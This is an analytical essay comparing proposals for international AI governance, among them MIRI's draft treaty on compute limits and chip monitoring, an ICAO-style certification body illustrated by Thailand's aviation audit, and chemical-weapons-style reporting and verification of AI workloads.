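An Executive Council would run the agreement that MIRI describes. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. They would set policy, pay for the budget and appoint a Director-General. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, with divisions that track chips, check what owners use them for, control research, collect intelligence and test models. Either Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

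The Director-General could act alone in an emergency, for example by lowering a FLOP limit overnight. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Other countries could join, but they would have little say. They could attend some debates by invitation and suggest amendments, which the Council could ignore. The test ban's council, by contrast, has 51 members. The drafters argue that no agreement could work without the two leading AI powers and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They leave open which other states might get a seat later.

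### What could developers still train?

Anyone could do a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without telling the agency. A developer would need permission for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the draft bans anything larger. It also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which is further training of a finished model. This would include models that already existed when the agreement took effect. Nobody can recall the many powerful models whose weights are already public, but a limit on post-training could stop people from improving those models much.

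These limits are very low by current standards. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the draft would allow. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit. Companies could keep running all of those models but could not train successors on the same scale.

If a run needed permission, the developer's government would first give the technical body an estimate of the total FLOP and supervised access to all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then check that the run used only techniques on the approved list, and both would have to approve it in writing. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training and could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities or behavior. Inspectors could not take any data away.

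Fairly modest projects would have to go through this process. By the drafters' figures, a French hospital with 100 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in a little over a day. It would need American and Chinese approval for any larger training run, unless the agency had exempted its work. The draft allows exemptions, even above the top limit, for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

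### Sixteen hidden chips

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared and monitored site. Smaller sets of chips could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

Suppose that somebody breaks the training limit using 16 unmonitored chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 50 percent utilization. Reaching the top limit would take:

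10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.5) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 4 years

The drafters' own estimate is two years. They assume that the chips store numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which is less precise but about twice as fast, and the draft counts those faster operations in full. The same calculation for all three limits gives:

| Limit | What happens above it | Time for 16 chips, 16-bit numbers | Time for 16 chips, 8-bit numbers |
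|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers need permission | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training | 5 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 4 years | 2 years |

The chip limit therefore works quite well with the top FLOP limit. A cheater with one small site would need years to train a forbidden model from scratch, which would give the agency a lot of time to catch them. The chip limit works less well with the limit on post-training, because the same cheater could take a powerful public model and exceed that limit within ten weeks.

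Ten small sites could also work together to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in ten weeks, using about $5 million worth of chips in total. The draft forbids this by treating chips that share a task as one cluster, wherever they are. But the agency would still have to find the sites, each drawing only about 22 kilowatts, and the drafters expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to locate.

### What would governments have to declare?

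Governments would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters in their territory and bring them into declared sites. They would give the technical body a register listing each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, any serial numbers, and how the chips are connected. They would update the register at least every 90 days.

A large data center could stay in place and in private hands. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Anyone who wanted to move chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get the agency's approval. Under the draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until the agency certifies its destruction.

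The agency would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and production would stop at any plant it could not monitor. The Council could cap annual world production of AI chips so that no country could build up a stockpile and then leave the agreement.

Inspectors would continuously check what the chips at declared sites were doing, using methods such as cameras, power readings and repeated computations. If those methods could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Sensitive sites, such as military data centers, might get less intrusive checks. The drafters acknowledge that other members could see this as unfair. That seems likely, since the countries with the most secret computing would benefit most.

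### Inspections that a suspect can veto

Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. Once the Council approved the request, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials from another member state could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

However, the Council has to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. This is a serious weakness, because the agreement's main purpose is to reassure the two rivals about each other. The agreement takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it.

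The draft partly makes up for this by requiring the agency to share everything it learned with both countries, whose intelligence services would run their own checks. Members would also have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. Inspections would therefore be one of several ways to expose a violation, though perhaps the only way to settle a dispute about what was inside a building.

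### Controls on research

Because better algorithms weaken any limit on compute, the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips, better ways to manufacture them, and training methods that would work outside monitored sites. The agency would ban some of this research and supervise the rest. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain legal.

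Each government would have to enforce the rules at home. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The drafters think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to frontier development.

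These are probably the hardest rules in the draft to enforce. The drafters expect intelligence agencies to notice a big secret project, but concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Aaron Scher of MIRI also acknowledged in a talk about the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that it is hard to tell harmless AI activities from dangerous ones.

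### What would happen after a breach?

A member accused of breaking the rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the member give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The Council needs consensus here too, so neither founding member could be found in violation without its own vote.

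As a last resort, the draft allows a member to act without the Council's approval if there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence. These "Protective Actions" include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The Council reviews the action afterward.

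Other members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as a provocation. The United States and China seem unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on their own territory. The drafters argue that countries would use force against such a threat whether or not a treaty allowed it, and that clear rules would deter cheating and limit abuse. This is a reasonable argument for having rules, but they would be much easier to apply to a weak country than to a nuclear power.

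### Which treaties does the draft borrow from?

The commentary cites precedents for each part of the draft. Many come from agreements between Washington and Moscow: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, and the START treaties, which reduced long-range nuclear weapons from 1991 onward.

| Part of the draft | Main precedents in the commentary |
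|---|---|
| General ban | Non-Proliferation Treaty; a protocol that bans blinding laser weapons |
| Council and technical body | INF and START treaties, which left verification to the parties; the IAEA's board |
| Training limits | Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons; Washington Naval Treaty of 1922; START I |
| Declared chip sites | Washington Naval Treaty; START I; Chemical Weapons Convention; IAEA inspections |
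| Chip production and sales | INF Treaty; Non-Proliferation Treaty; Chemical Weapons Convention; export control groups |
| Checks on chip use | START I's exchange of data from missile tests; IAEA cameras and sensors |
| Research controls | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946; US export and secrecy laws; IAEA interviews with nuclear plant operators |
| Intelligence and challenge inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention; ABM, INF and New START treaties; the CTBT |
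| Disputes | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Protective Actions | UN Charter; sanctions and attacks on Iran's nuclear program; the bombing of Iraq in 1998 |
| Tests of new models | START I; the IAEA's public reports |
| Amendment and withdrawal | Non-Proliferation Treaty; Chemical Weapons Convention; Outer Space Treaty |

The drafters point out that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to something, not that it will work for AI. The precedents are also stronger for some provisions than for others. Governments have often accepted numerical limits, lists of sites and visits by inspectors. For the ban on research, the commentary relies mainly on American secrecy laws and on voluntary restraint by scientists, such as the limits biologists placed on some genetic experiments in 1975. A treaty that stopped a whole field of civilian research worldwide would be largely new.

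### Two designs with fewer bans

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, also wants hard limits on computation, but would limit both training and the speed at which a finished model runs. Those responsible for the hardware would tell a national agency and an international one how much computing it did. Security features in the chips would help enforce the limits. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, thinks this is practical because few companies make AI chips.

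The limit on running speed deals with a problem that MIRI's draft mostly does not address. A model good enough at AI research could make AI more dangerous by running, without any new training. MIRI's draft focuses on training because existing models did not seem capable of this in August 2025. That choice is harder to justify now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies. The draft would forbid using those models for banned research, but it would not stop them from running.

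Aguirre relies more on the courts and less on prohibitions. Developers of AI that combined high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of safer systems would get some protection from lawsuits. Governments could start introducing these rules at home without waiting for a treaty. But liability works only if a court can still award damages after the harm, so it would be of little use against the loss of human control that Aguirre fears most.

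*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a March 2025 paper by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a more permissive Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Exceeding a compute threshold would trigger rigorous oversight instead of a ban. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

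Governments would more readily accept audits by safety institutes, because the audits would forbid nothing until somebody had found a problem. But the auditors' job would be much harder. Under MIRI's draft, an inspector mainly has to measure a training run, while the safety institutes would have to recognize a dangerous model and then agree to stop a valuable project. MIRI would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but it settled for compute as a proxy.

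### Are the limits too low, or soon out of date?

One objection to MIRI's draft is that its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far too low. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level, and none had caused a catastrophe. MIRI replies that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high could be a fatal mistake. It also wants the limit to include a margin for better algorithms. That is a good reason to set the limit below the danger level, but it doesn't show where that level is.

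Others might object that a fixed limit will soon be too high. The proposal uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit would have to drop to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by December 2026 to stay as strict as when it was published, and the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to about five. Within three years, that cluster would have to be smaller than a single H100. If the limit stayed the same, a run at the limit after five years would be as effective as one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, about half the size of Grok 4's.

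Progress may also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The agency could respond by lowering its limits, and it would test models trained under the agreement to see whether they were becoming more capable. But if the limits kept falling, they would eventually cover ordinary home computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

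The drafters rely mainly on the ban on research, which is supposed to slow this progress enough for the limits to last. The compute limit is fairly easy to enforce, but it would gradually stop working without the research ban, which is much harder to enforce. The drafters acknowledge this, and add that the agreement would not survive if a different approach to AI succeeded with far less compute.

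### How much would it cost?

The drafters accept that the world would lose useful AI systems, that companies and financial markets would suffer, and that the United States would give up its lead. They tried to limit these losses by letting companies keep their chips, run existing models and develop specialized tools. They rejected a stricter plan to shut down chip factories and destroy existing chips. Under that plan, a cheater would need perhaps a decade to rebuild, but the losses would be far greater.

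*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defends the remaining cost mainly by comparing it with the risk. It cites surveys and public statements in which many experts put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI at around 10 percent. If that is right, almost any economic loss would be worth accepting to prevent it. The argument will not persuade someone who thinks the risk is thousands of times smaller, and the agency's design cannot settle that disagreement.

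### Who would control the agency?

An agency that tracks chips, reads training code and interviews scientists could become a tool of repression. The drafters acknowledge this danger but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest that narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries could limit abuse.

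The agreement addresses worries about companies better than worries about governments, because it would give the United States and China a permanent veto over everyone else's larger training runs. Smaller countries would get protection from a dangerous technology and continued access to chips, but no vote on whether the rules were still necessary. The stated justification is that the arrangement reflects existing power, and the two countries probably would not accept much less.

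### What about countries that stay out?

A country outside the agreement could defeat its purpose by building superintelligence on its own. It could also attract researchers from countries inside, or sell AI services more cheaply because its companies would not face inspections. MIRI concedes that a pause cannot eliminate the risk unless it is worldwide.

The best part of MIRI's reply is that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, they would control nearly every step in making advanced AI chips and would refuse to sell to outsiders. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would slowly lose value. MIRI thinks such a country might still overcome the shortage through better algorithms, but only after many years of research. This makes it vital to bring in every country that already has a lot of chips.

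Countries that joined would get access to shared computing for approved uses, and poorer members would also get technical and financial help. Countries that did not join would face bans on their AI services, then sanctions, and eventually Protective Actions. It would be illegal for people from member countries to do or support banned research anywhere, even if they moved abroad.

MIRI cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as examples of how this pressure might work. These examples are not very reassuring, because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The nuclear order has survived that failure, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, humanity would not survive a single failure to stop someone from building it.

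To prevent a similar exit, the draft would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The drafters found no earlier treaty with such demanding terms. A government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, so the other members would have to decide within those 12 months whether to use force.

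## Could a body certify countries and leave firms to national regulators?

MIRI's inspectors would work inside data centers and read companies' training code. A less intrusive design leaves that work to each country's regulator and has an international organization check the regulator. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, call this body the International AI Organization (IAIO). It would set minimum standards, audit whether a country's laws and regulators meet them, and certify the countries that pass. Other countries would restrict trade with those that fail.

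Only countries could earn a certificate. An AI company would deal with its national regulator and might never meet anyone from the IAIO. (Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which such a regulator would oversee.)

### What would a country have to do?

Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of license that the standards could require, with thresholds that they offer as examples:

- A license to develop and deploy any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
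- A license for companies that train models above a certain amount of compute. They would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules in the past.
- A license for data centers with more than 1,000 AI chips. The operator would account for every chip it bought, turn away unlicensed customers, and report customers who train frontier models.

MIRI's draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas here that figure is only where licensing begins. It fits the chip threshold fairly well. At 40 percent utilization, 1,000 chips as fast as an H100 would reach it in about a month:

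10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

A developer could try to avoid the rules by splitting a training run among several smaller data centers. Trager and colleagues expect operators' reports to help regulators notice this, but a data center below the threshold would not have to file any.

### A country that passes and a country that fails

Suppose Country A creates these licenses and an agency with enough engineers to run the system. A company there plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Before the run starts, the company tells the agency how it will train the model, on what data and with which chips. The company or an outside tester evaluates the risks. The agency then checks that the run took place on the declared chips, perhaps with a method like Shavit's, and sets conditions for release, such as protection against theft of the weights.

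IAIO auditors later visit and study the law and the agency's resources and results, but they don't need to see the company's code. Country A gets its certificate and continues to buy foreign chips and sell AI products abroad.

Country B has copied Country A's law word for word. Its agency has six employees, has never refused a license, and has overlooked a data center with 5,000 chips, so the IAIO refuses to certify Country B. Certified countries then stop selling it AI chips and ban imports of goods whose supply chains include its AI. A carmaker in Country A that uses a Country B model in its driving software has to replace the model or lose its export markets.

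Country B can hire more engineers, ask the IAIO for help, or let the IAIO monitor its companies directly. Trager and colleagues intend this last option mainly for small or poor countries that can't afford their own technical agency. Country B would still have to punish offenders itself, and it could then apply for another audit.

In a stronger version of the design, Country A would have to restrict trade with Country B to keep its own certificate. Sanctions often fail because each government hopes others will bear the cost. Under this rule, a government would have to make an effort to avoid imposing them. But governments would be slower to accept the rule, and if one big market left, others might follow.

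World Trade Organization rules probably allow these restrictions. Trager and colleagues point to exceptions for safety and essential security, although a ban might fail if a less restrictive measure would have worked. Enforcing the restrictions seems harder than justifying them legally. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, but they can't see which model was used to help design a car, and a freely downloadable model never passes through customs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve.

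### Planes, ships and dirty money

Three existing organizations work roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. ICAO can't ground a plane, but national regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can. The FAA may also bar a country's airlines from the US if that country's oversight falls below ICAO standards. China accepts foreign pilots' licenses only if they meet ICAO's minimum.

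The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way, and ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes "black" and "grey" lists of countries with weak controls. It also assesses whether a country achieves 11 practical outcomes, so good laws are not enough to pass. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to do something similar because of cases like Country B.

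Trager and colleagues point out that the number of civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. They also report that compliance with the money laundering standards rose from 36 percent of countries in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. Neither comparison is strong evidence that audits work. Aircraft also became far better over those 75 years, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can easily measure how much money laundering takes place.

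### What did a failed audit cost Thailand?

ICAO inspected Thailand's aviation regulator in January 2015. The regulator had 90 days to submit a plan to correct the problems, and ICAO rejected the first draft, according to ch-aviation's *ICAO officially institutes an SSC against Thailand*. On 18 June, ICAO put a red flag next to Thailand's name on its website. The audit had produced 572 findings, including 33 "significant safety concerns", according to CAAT, the regulator that Thailand set up afterward. *Evaluation of the Country Portfolio of Thailand* (Farice and Tayyab, 2024), a review for ICAO, gives the overall score as 34 percent, down from 80 percent in 2005.

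According to GantNews, the flag meant that the government was not supervising its airlines well enough, not necessarily that any particular airline was unsafe. Twelve other countries had the same flag at the time, including Angola, Kazakhstan and Uruguay.

Thai airlines still suffered as a result. China, South Korea and Japan stopped them from flying charters and opening new routes, according to Payload Asia. In December the FAA downgraded Thailand too. AviationPros' *FAA Announces Revised Safety Rating for the Kingdom of Thailand* explains that Thai airlines could keep their existing services to the United States but could not add any. The FAA's downgrade had little effect because the only Thai airline with an American route had already dropped it in October, according to Srisamran and Kantaumong, analysts at a Thai bank.

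Thailand responded by breaking up its aviation department. It gave regulation to CAAT and moved the airports and accident investigations elsewhere. CAAT hired technical staff, rewrote regulations and made every international airline apply for certification again. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, after more than two years, although 463 findings remained and the score was still only about 41 percent. The score had risen to 65 percent by 2019 but slipped to about 62 percent by the time of Farice and Tayyab's review. The Thaiger's *Thailand aces global aviation safety audit with sky-high score* reports a preliminary 91 percent from a later audit.

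A few important neighbors froze the growth of Thailand's airlines, and that was apparently enough to make the government rebuild its regulator, without anyone grounding the whole fleet. AI regulators could use a similar penalty, for example by blocking new chip sales while letting existing contracts continue. But the process took two years even though Thailand was trying to comply, and two years is a long time in AI.

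### What would the IAIO know?

ICAO's auditors check a state's oversight for eight elements, which CAAT lists. These elements give a good idea of the evidence an international AI body would receive. The AI examples in the table are illustrations, because Trager and colleagues specify only that the IAIO would assess a country's laws, its capacity to enforce them and probably its results.

| What ICAO checks | What an AI auditor might ask for |
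|---|---|
| Primary legislation | The law that requires licenses |
| Specific regulations | Compute thresholds and security rules |
| The state's oversight system | Which agency is responsible, and its budget and powers |
| Technical staff | How many engineers the agency has, and their training |
| Technical guidance and tools | Methods for estimating training compute and testing models |
| Licensing | How the agency decides on applications |
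| Surveillance | How often it inspects companies and data centers |
| Resolution of safety concerns | Fines, suspended licenses and unsolved problems |

The national regulator would hold the size of each training run, the number of chips in each building, and any model weights, code or training data. The IAIO would not routinely receive this information. Trager and colleagues describe this arrangement as a "firewall" between companies' secrets and foreign officials. They worry that governments with weaker AI industries would use an international inspectorate to learn how the leaders in AI build their models, as some governments are thought to have used the IAEA in a similar way.

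Two optional features would give the IAIO more detail. It could keep a register of where AI chips are and who owns them. In countries that asked for its monitoring service, it would also see company data directly, but the leading AI states would be the least likely to ask.

Secrecy also makes it harder to write good standards. The IAIO would have to lower its FLOP threshold as algorithms improved, but a government would be reluctant to reveal a breakthrough by one of its own companies. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a new threshold without explaining why, and they accept that other countries might find this less convincing. They also think some standards, such as a test of whether a model gives instructions for terrorism, need little secret knowledge.

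### Would trade penalties bind the United States and China?

Thailand was easy to pressure because air transport and spending by tourists who arrived by air amounted to about 15.5 percent of its GDP in 2019, and its airlines needed other countries' permission to fly abroad. The leading AI states depend on others much less. American companies design most of the best AI chips and sell many of the best models, so a country that banned American AI would badly harm itself. China makes some of its own chips and has a huge home market. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so threatening China with an export ban would have less effect.

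The United States has also shown that it can use restrictions on AI trade against all other countries. In June 2026 it barred Anthropic from providing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person without a license. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch them off for everyone, and they were unavailable for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The episode is evidence that trade controls on AI services can work very quickly, at least when the developer's own government imposes them.

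Rasser adds that the United States has no trusted, standardized process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models. If so, the country with the strongest AI industry might fail an honest audit today. The IAIO would then have to either refuse to certify it, which could end the arrangement, or lower its standards.

Trager and colleagues concede that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. They propose making membership attractive. The states with the most advanced AI industries could have reserved seats on the board, as states with advanced nuclear technology do at the IAEA. Their companies would get access to a large market with one set of minimum rules, and companies that already face strict rules at home would want foreign rivals to face them too. If the great powers still refused, a smaller group of countries could start without them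 and expand later.

That is a reasonable way to start a body, but a group without the United States or China would have little influence over most frontier training. Trager was more cautious a year later, when Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared a verification-based system with a non-proliferation regime and an international monopoly on advanced AI, and judged it too soon to tell which was most feasible.

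Martin and Kelly (2026), two legal commentators writing for *Just Security*, are more optimistic. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If so, neither would need the threat of trade penalties to join, and the main task would be to show each that the other was complying. In the second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that are open to verification, reporting and independent audit. Audits of the development process would examine companies much more directly than the IAIO's audits of regulators. They would therefore give a suspicious rival better evidence, but they would also bring back the risk to trade secrets that the 2023 design tries to avoid.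 Even if such audits are feasible, it remains an open question whether an international body should carry them out.

### Is military AI left out?

The proposal deliberately excludes AI systems built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work, and covers all others. Trager and colleagues think military AI needs rules too, but they would begin with civilian AI because private companies lead the field, governments were already discussing how to regulate them, and arms control is slow and often fails. They cite an estimate that in 2022 the US government invested about $3 billion in AI and American companies invested about $47 billion.

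They hope that civilian rules will gradually influence the armed forces, which buy much of their technology from civilian suppliers, and that inspectors will learn methods they can later use on military systems. This may well happen, but in the meantime a government could avoid the limits by putting a large training run under its defense ministry. The run would use the same chips as a civilian run and could produce the same model, but no IAIO standard would apply to it.

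Verifying military AI has not become much easier. Harack and colleagues, including Trager, concluded in 2025 that governments could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, but they expected severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Detecting a secret training run in a military data center is therefore limited more by access than by technology, and certification does not provide that access.

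### How would anyone find a lax regulator?

The audit is the main method, and Thailand's case shows its limits. The country's score fell from 80 to 34 percent between 2005 and 2015, and those two figures don't show when the decline began. The FAA's own checks did not help much, since it confirmed Thailand's good rating in 2008 and did not reassess the country until July 2015, after ICAO's red flag. Farice and Tayyab conclude that infrequent audits, with no other form of continuous monitoring, make it hard to find problems in time. A large training run can take only a few months, so it could start and finish between audits.

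An AI auditor would also have less to examine. Ansari points out that the rules introduced in the European Union and the United States relied on developers' own compute figures, and that neither they nor Britain had an independent technical way to check such figures. The American reporting rule lasted until January 2025. An auditor could confirm that a regulator collects the figures, but not that they are accurate.

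A regulator that looks competent but cheats is harder to catch. Thailand's regulator lacked staff and procedures, which auditors are good at noticing. A government that wanted its leading company to win an AI race could employ plenty of engineers, keep excellent files and quietly ignore one training run.

Trager and colleagues suggest several ways to check more than a country's paperwork. Other countries could make their own assessments, as the FAA does. Intelligence services could share what they know, under confidentiality rules like those the IAEA adopted after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq. Some countries might also accept outside monitoring of their companies in return for better access to trade, though Trager and colleagues expect this to be controversial.

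The optional chip register would probably help most. If factory and shipping records showed that a country had received 50,000 AI chips, and its regulator had licensed data centers containing only 20,000, the IAIO could ask about the other 30,000 without seeing any company's code.

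## What would AI firms report, and to whom?

Trager and colleagues would leave company data with national regulators, and their international body would audit only the regulators. Many other designs need the data itself, such as how many chips a company runs and what it uses them for. Companies could report this to their own government, which would pass it to an international body. The body could also receive data directly from companies or from the chips in their data centers. Or companies could publish independently audited figures without waiting for a treaty, and governments could join later.

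### How chemical companies report

Several AI designs cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. Chemical companies have reported through their governments since it took effect in 1997. The convention's obligations fall on states. Article VI (*Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) makes each member responsible for the use of toxic chemicals on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control.

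A company's own obligations come from national law. In Britain, a 1996 act requires companies, universities and individuals that work with certain chemicals to supply information and admit OPCW inspectors, according to the UK National Authority's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). The National Authority is the government office that deals with the OPCW. It collects information from about 350 organizations a year, in four steps:

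1. The authority serves a legal notice on the company. The notice requires a full and accurate declaration by a set date, as the UK National Authority's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) explains.

2. The company files its declaration in the authority's secure online database.

3. The authority sends the declarations to the OPCW through another secure system. Figures for the past year are due within 90 days of its end. Forecasts for the coming year are due 60 or 90 days before it starts, depending on the chemical.

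4. The OPCW chooses some of the declared sites and inspects them to check the information.

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents, while factories often make Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities for ordinary purposes. A site must file a declaration if it makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, but the OPCW can inspect it only above 200 tonnes, according to the UK National Authority's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025). An AI treaty could also set two thresholds, for example by requiring declarations from 10²⁴ FLOP and allowing inspections from 10²⁵ FLOP.

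The OPCW receives information about smaller quantities of chemicals only as national totals. In 2024, 257 British organizations contributed to those totals, and no more than 80 filed their own declarations. A similar system of national totals would suit universities and small companies with a few AI chips. The OPCW carried out nine inspections of British industrial sites in 2024, and one of a military site that stores old chemical weapons.

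### What happens during an inspection?

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hosts the inspectors under the rules in its *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. The OPCW gives the government at least 48 hours' notice before inspecting a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals. The government then notifies the company in writing, normally within six hours, and asks for its consent.

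A company can refuse, but if it has not agreed within four hours, BIS will seek a warrant. In a challenge inspection, BIS would help the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant.

BIS officials lead the visit and escort the inspectors throughout. The inspectors can look at production equipment, read records, interview staff and take photographs and samples. If they ask to see something the company considers irrelevant, the leader of the American team decides whether the request is reasonable. Inspectors cannot see technology under military export controls without the government's permission. The visit lasts up to 96 hours unless both teams agree to extend it. A plant of this type can receive at most two visits a year. The company can discuss the preliminary findings with the inspectors and later send BIS its comments on the final report.

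An AI developer might welcome such an escort, because an official from its own government would be there to protect its secrets. A rival government would probably be less reassured, since the official would work for the country under suspicion.

Inspectors are normally allowed to test chemical samples only for undeclared chemicals on the treaty's lists, which protects the company's other formulas. AI inspectors have no mature test like this. The closest is repeating part of a training run in a sealed cluster, which engineers are still working out how to do securely.

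Many sites also have a facility agreement between the US government and the OPCW that sets out inspection procedures. The company can comment on a draft and observe the negotiations, but it isn't a party to the agreement. Companies have no seat on the OPCW's governing organs either. The member states elect its 41-member Executive Council, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

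### Would this work for AI?

Routing reports through governments has a big practical advantage, because countries could adapt laws and procedures they have used for decades. Companies would deal with officials who work under familiar courts and secrecy rules. The reporting schedule would have to change, though, because an annual declaration would often describe a model that customers were already using. Forecasts would help only if developers had to update them whenever their plans changed.

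The main weakness of reporting through governments is that a government can alter or withhold what its companies tell it. Wasil and colleagues write that the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate and relied on states to report on themselves. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the program. An AI body that received only government declarations could fail in the same way, so it would need inspections or an independent source of information, such as chipmakers' sales records.

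Companies can also strongly influence such agreements without a vote. The United States rejected a proposed method of verifying compliance with that convention, partly because the method might have exposed proprietary information. AI developers have at least as much to protect, and their governments would probably raise the same objection.

### Reporting directly to an international body

Some designs would send data directly to the international body instead of through a government. Aguirre would have those responsible for AI hardware report to both a national and an international agency, and a proposal from Uppsala would use voluntary telemetry, meaning readings that equipment sends automatically. The body would receive the information sooner, and no ministry could edit it first.

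Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* suggests that the parties agree on a few narrow claims that outsiders can check, so the equipment would not have to send much. One claim might be that certain chips are running finished models rather than training new ones. Another might be that a company's internal research uses a specific model that has passed agreed tests. The developer would keep its model weights, training data, customers' data and unrelated details of its data centers private.

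Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It would monitor the network connections and repeat some of the computations. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers. There, a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. This is a sensible way to find out whether the technology works, but a few racks are much smaller than a data center with 100,000 chips.

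*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a nonexpert's overview, argues that tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready to deploy. Governments that agreed to pause training now would therefore probably have to switch off their data centers and use satellites and inspectors to check that they stayed off. Better equipment could later allow the data centers to reopen, which would make the treaty much less expensive.

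Direct reporting would still require national law, because a treaty between governments would not normally create a duty that the international body could enforce against a company by itself. A company could also agree to report in a contract, perhaps as a condition of buying chips. If the company then disconnected the reporting equipment, the body would notice the missing signal, but it would still need a government to impose a penalty.

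Companies that dealt directly with the body might reasonably ask for a say in how it was run. Giving them votes would be risky, because they would then help set the rules for their own supervision.

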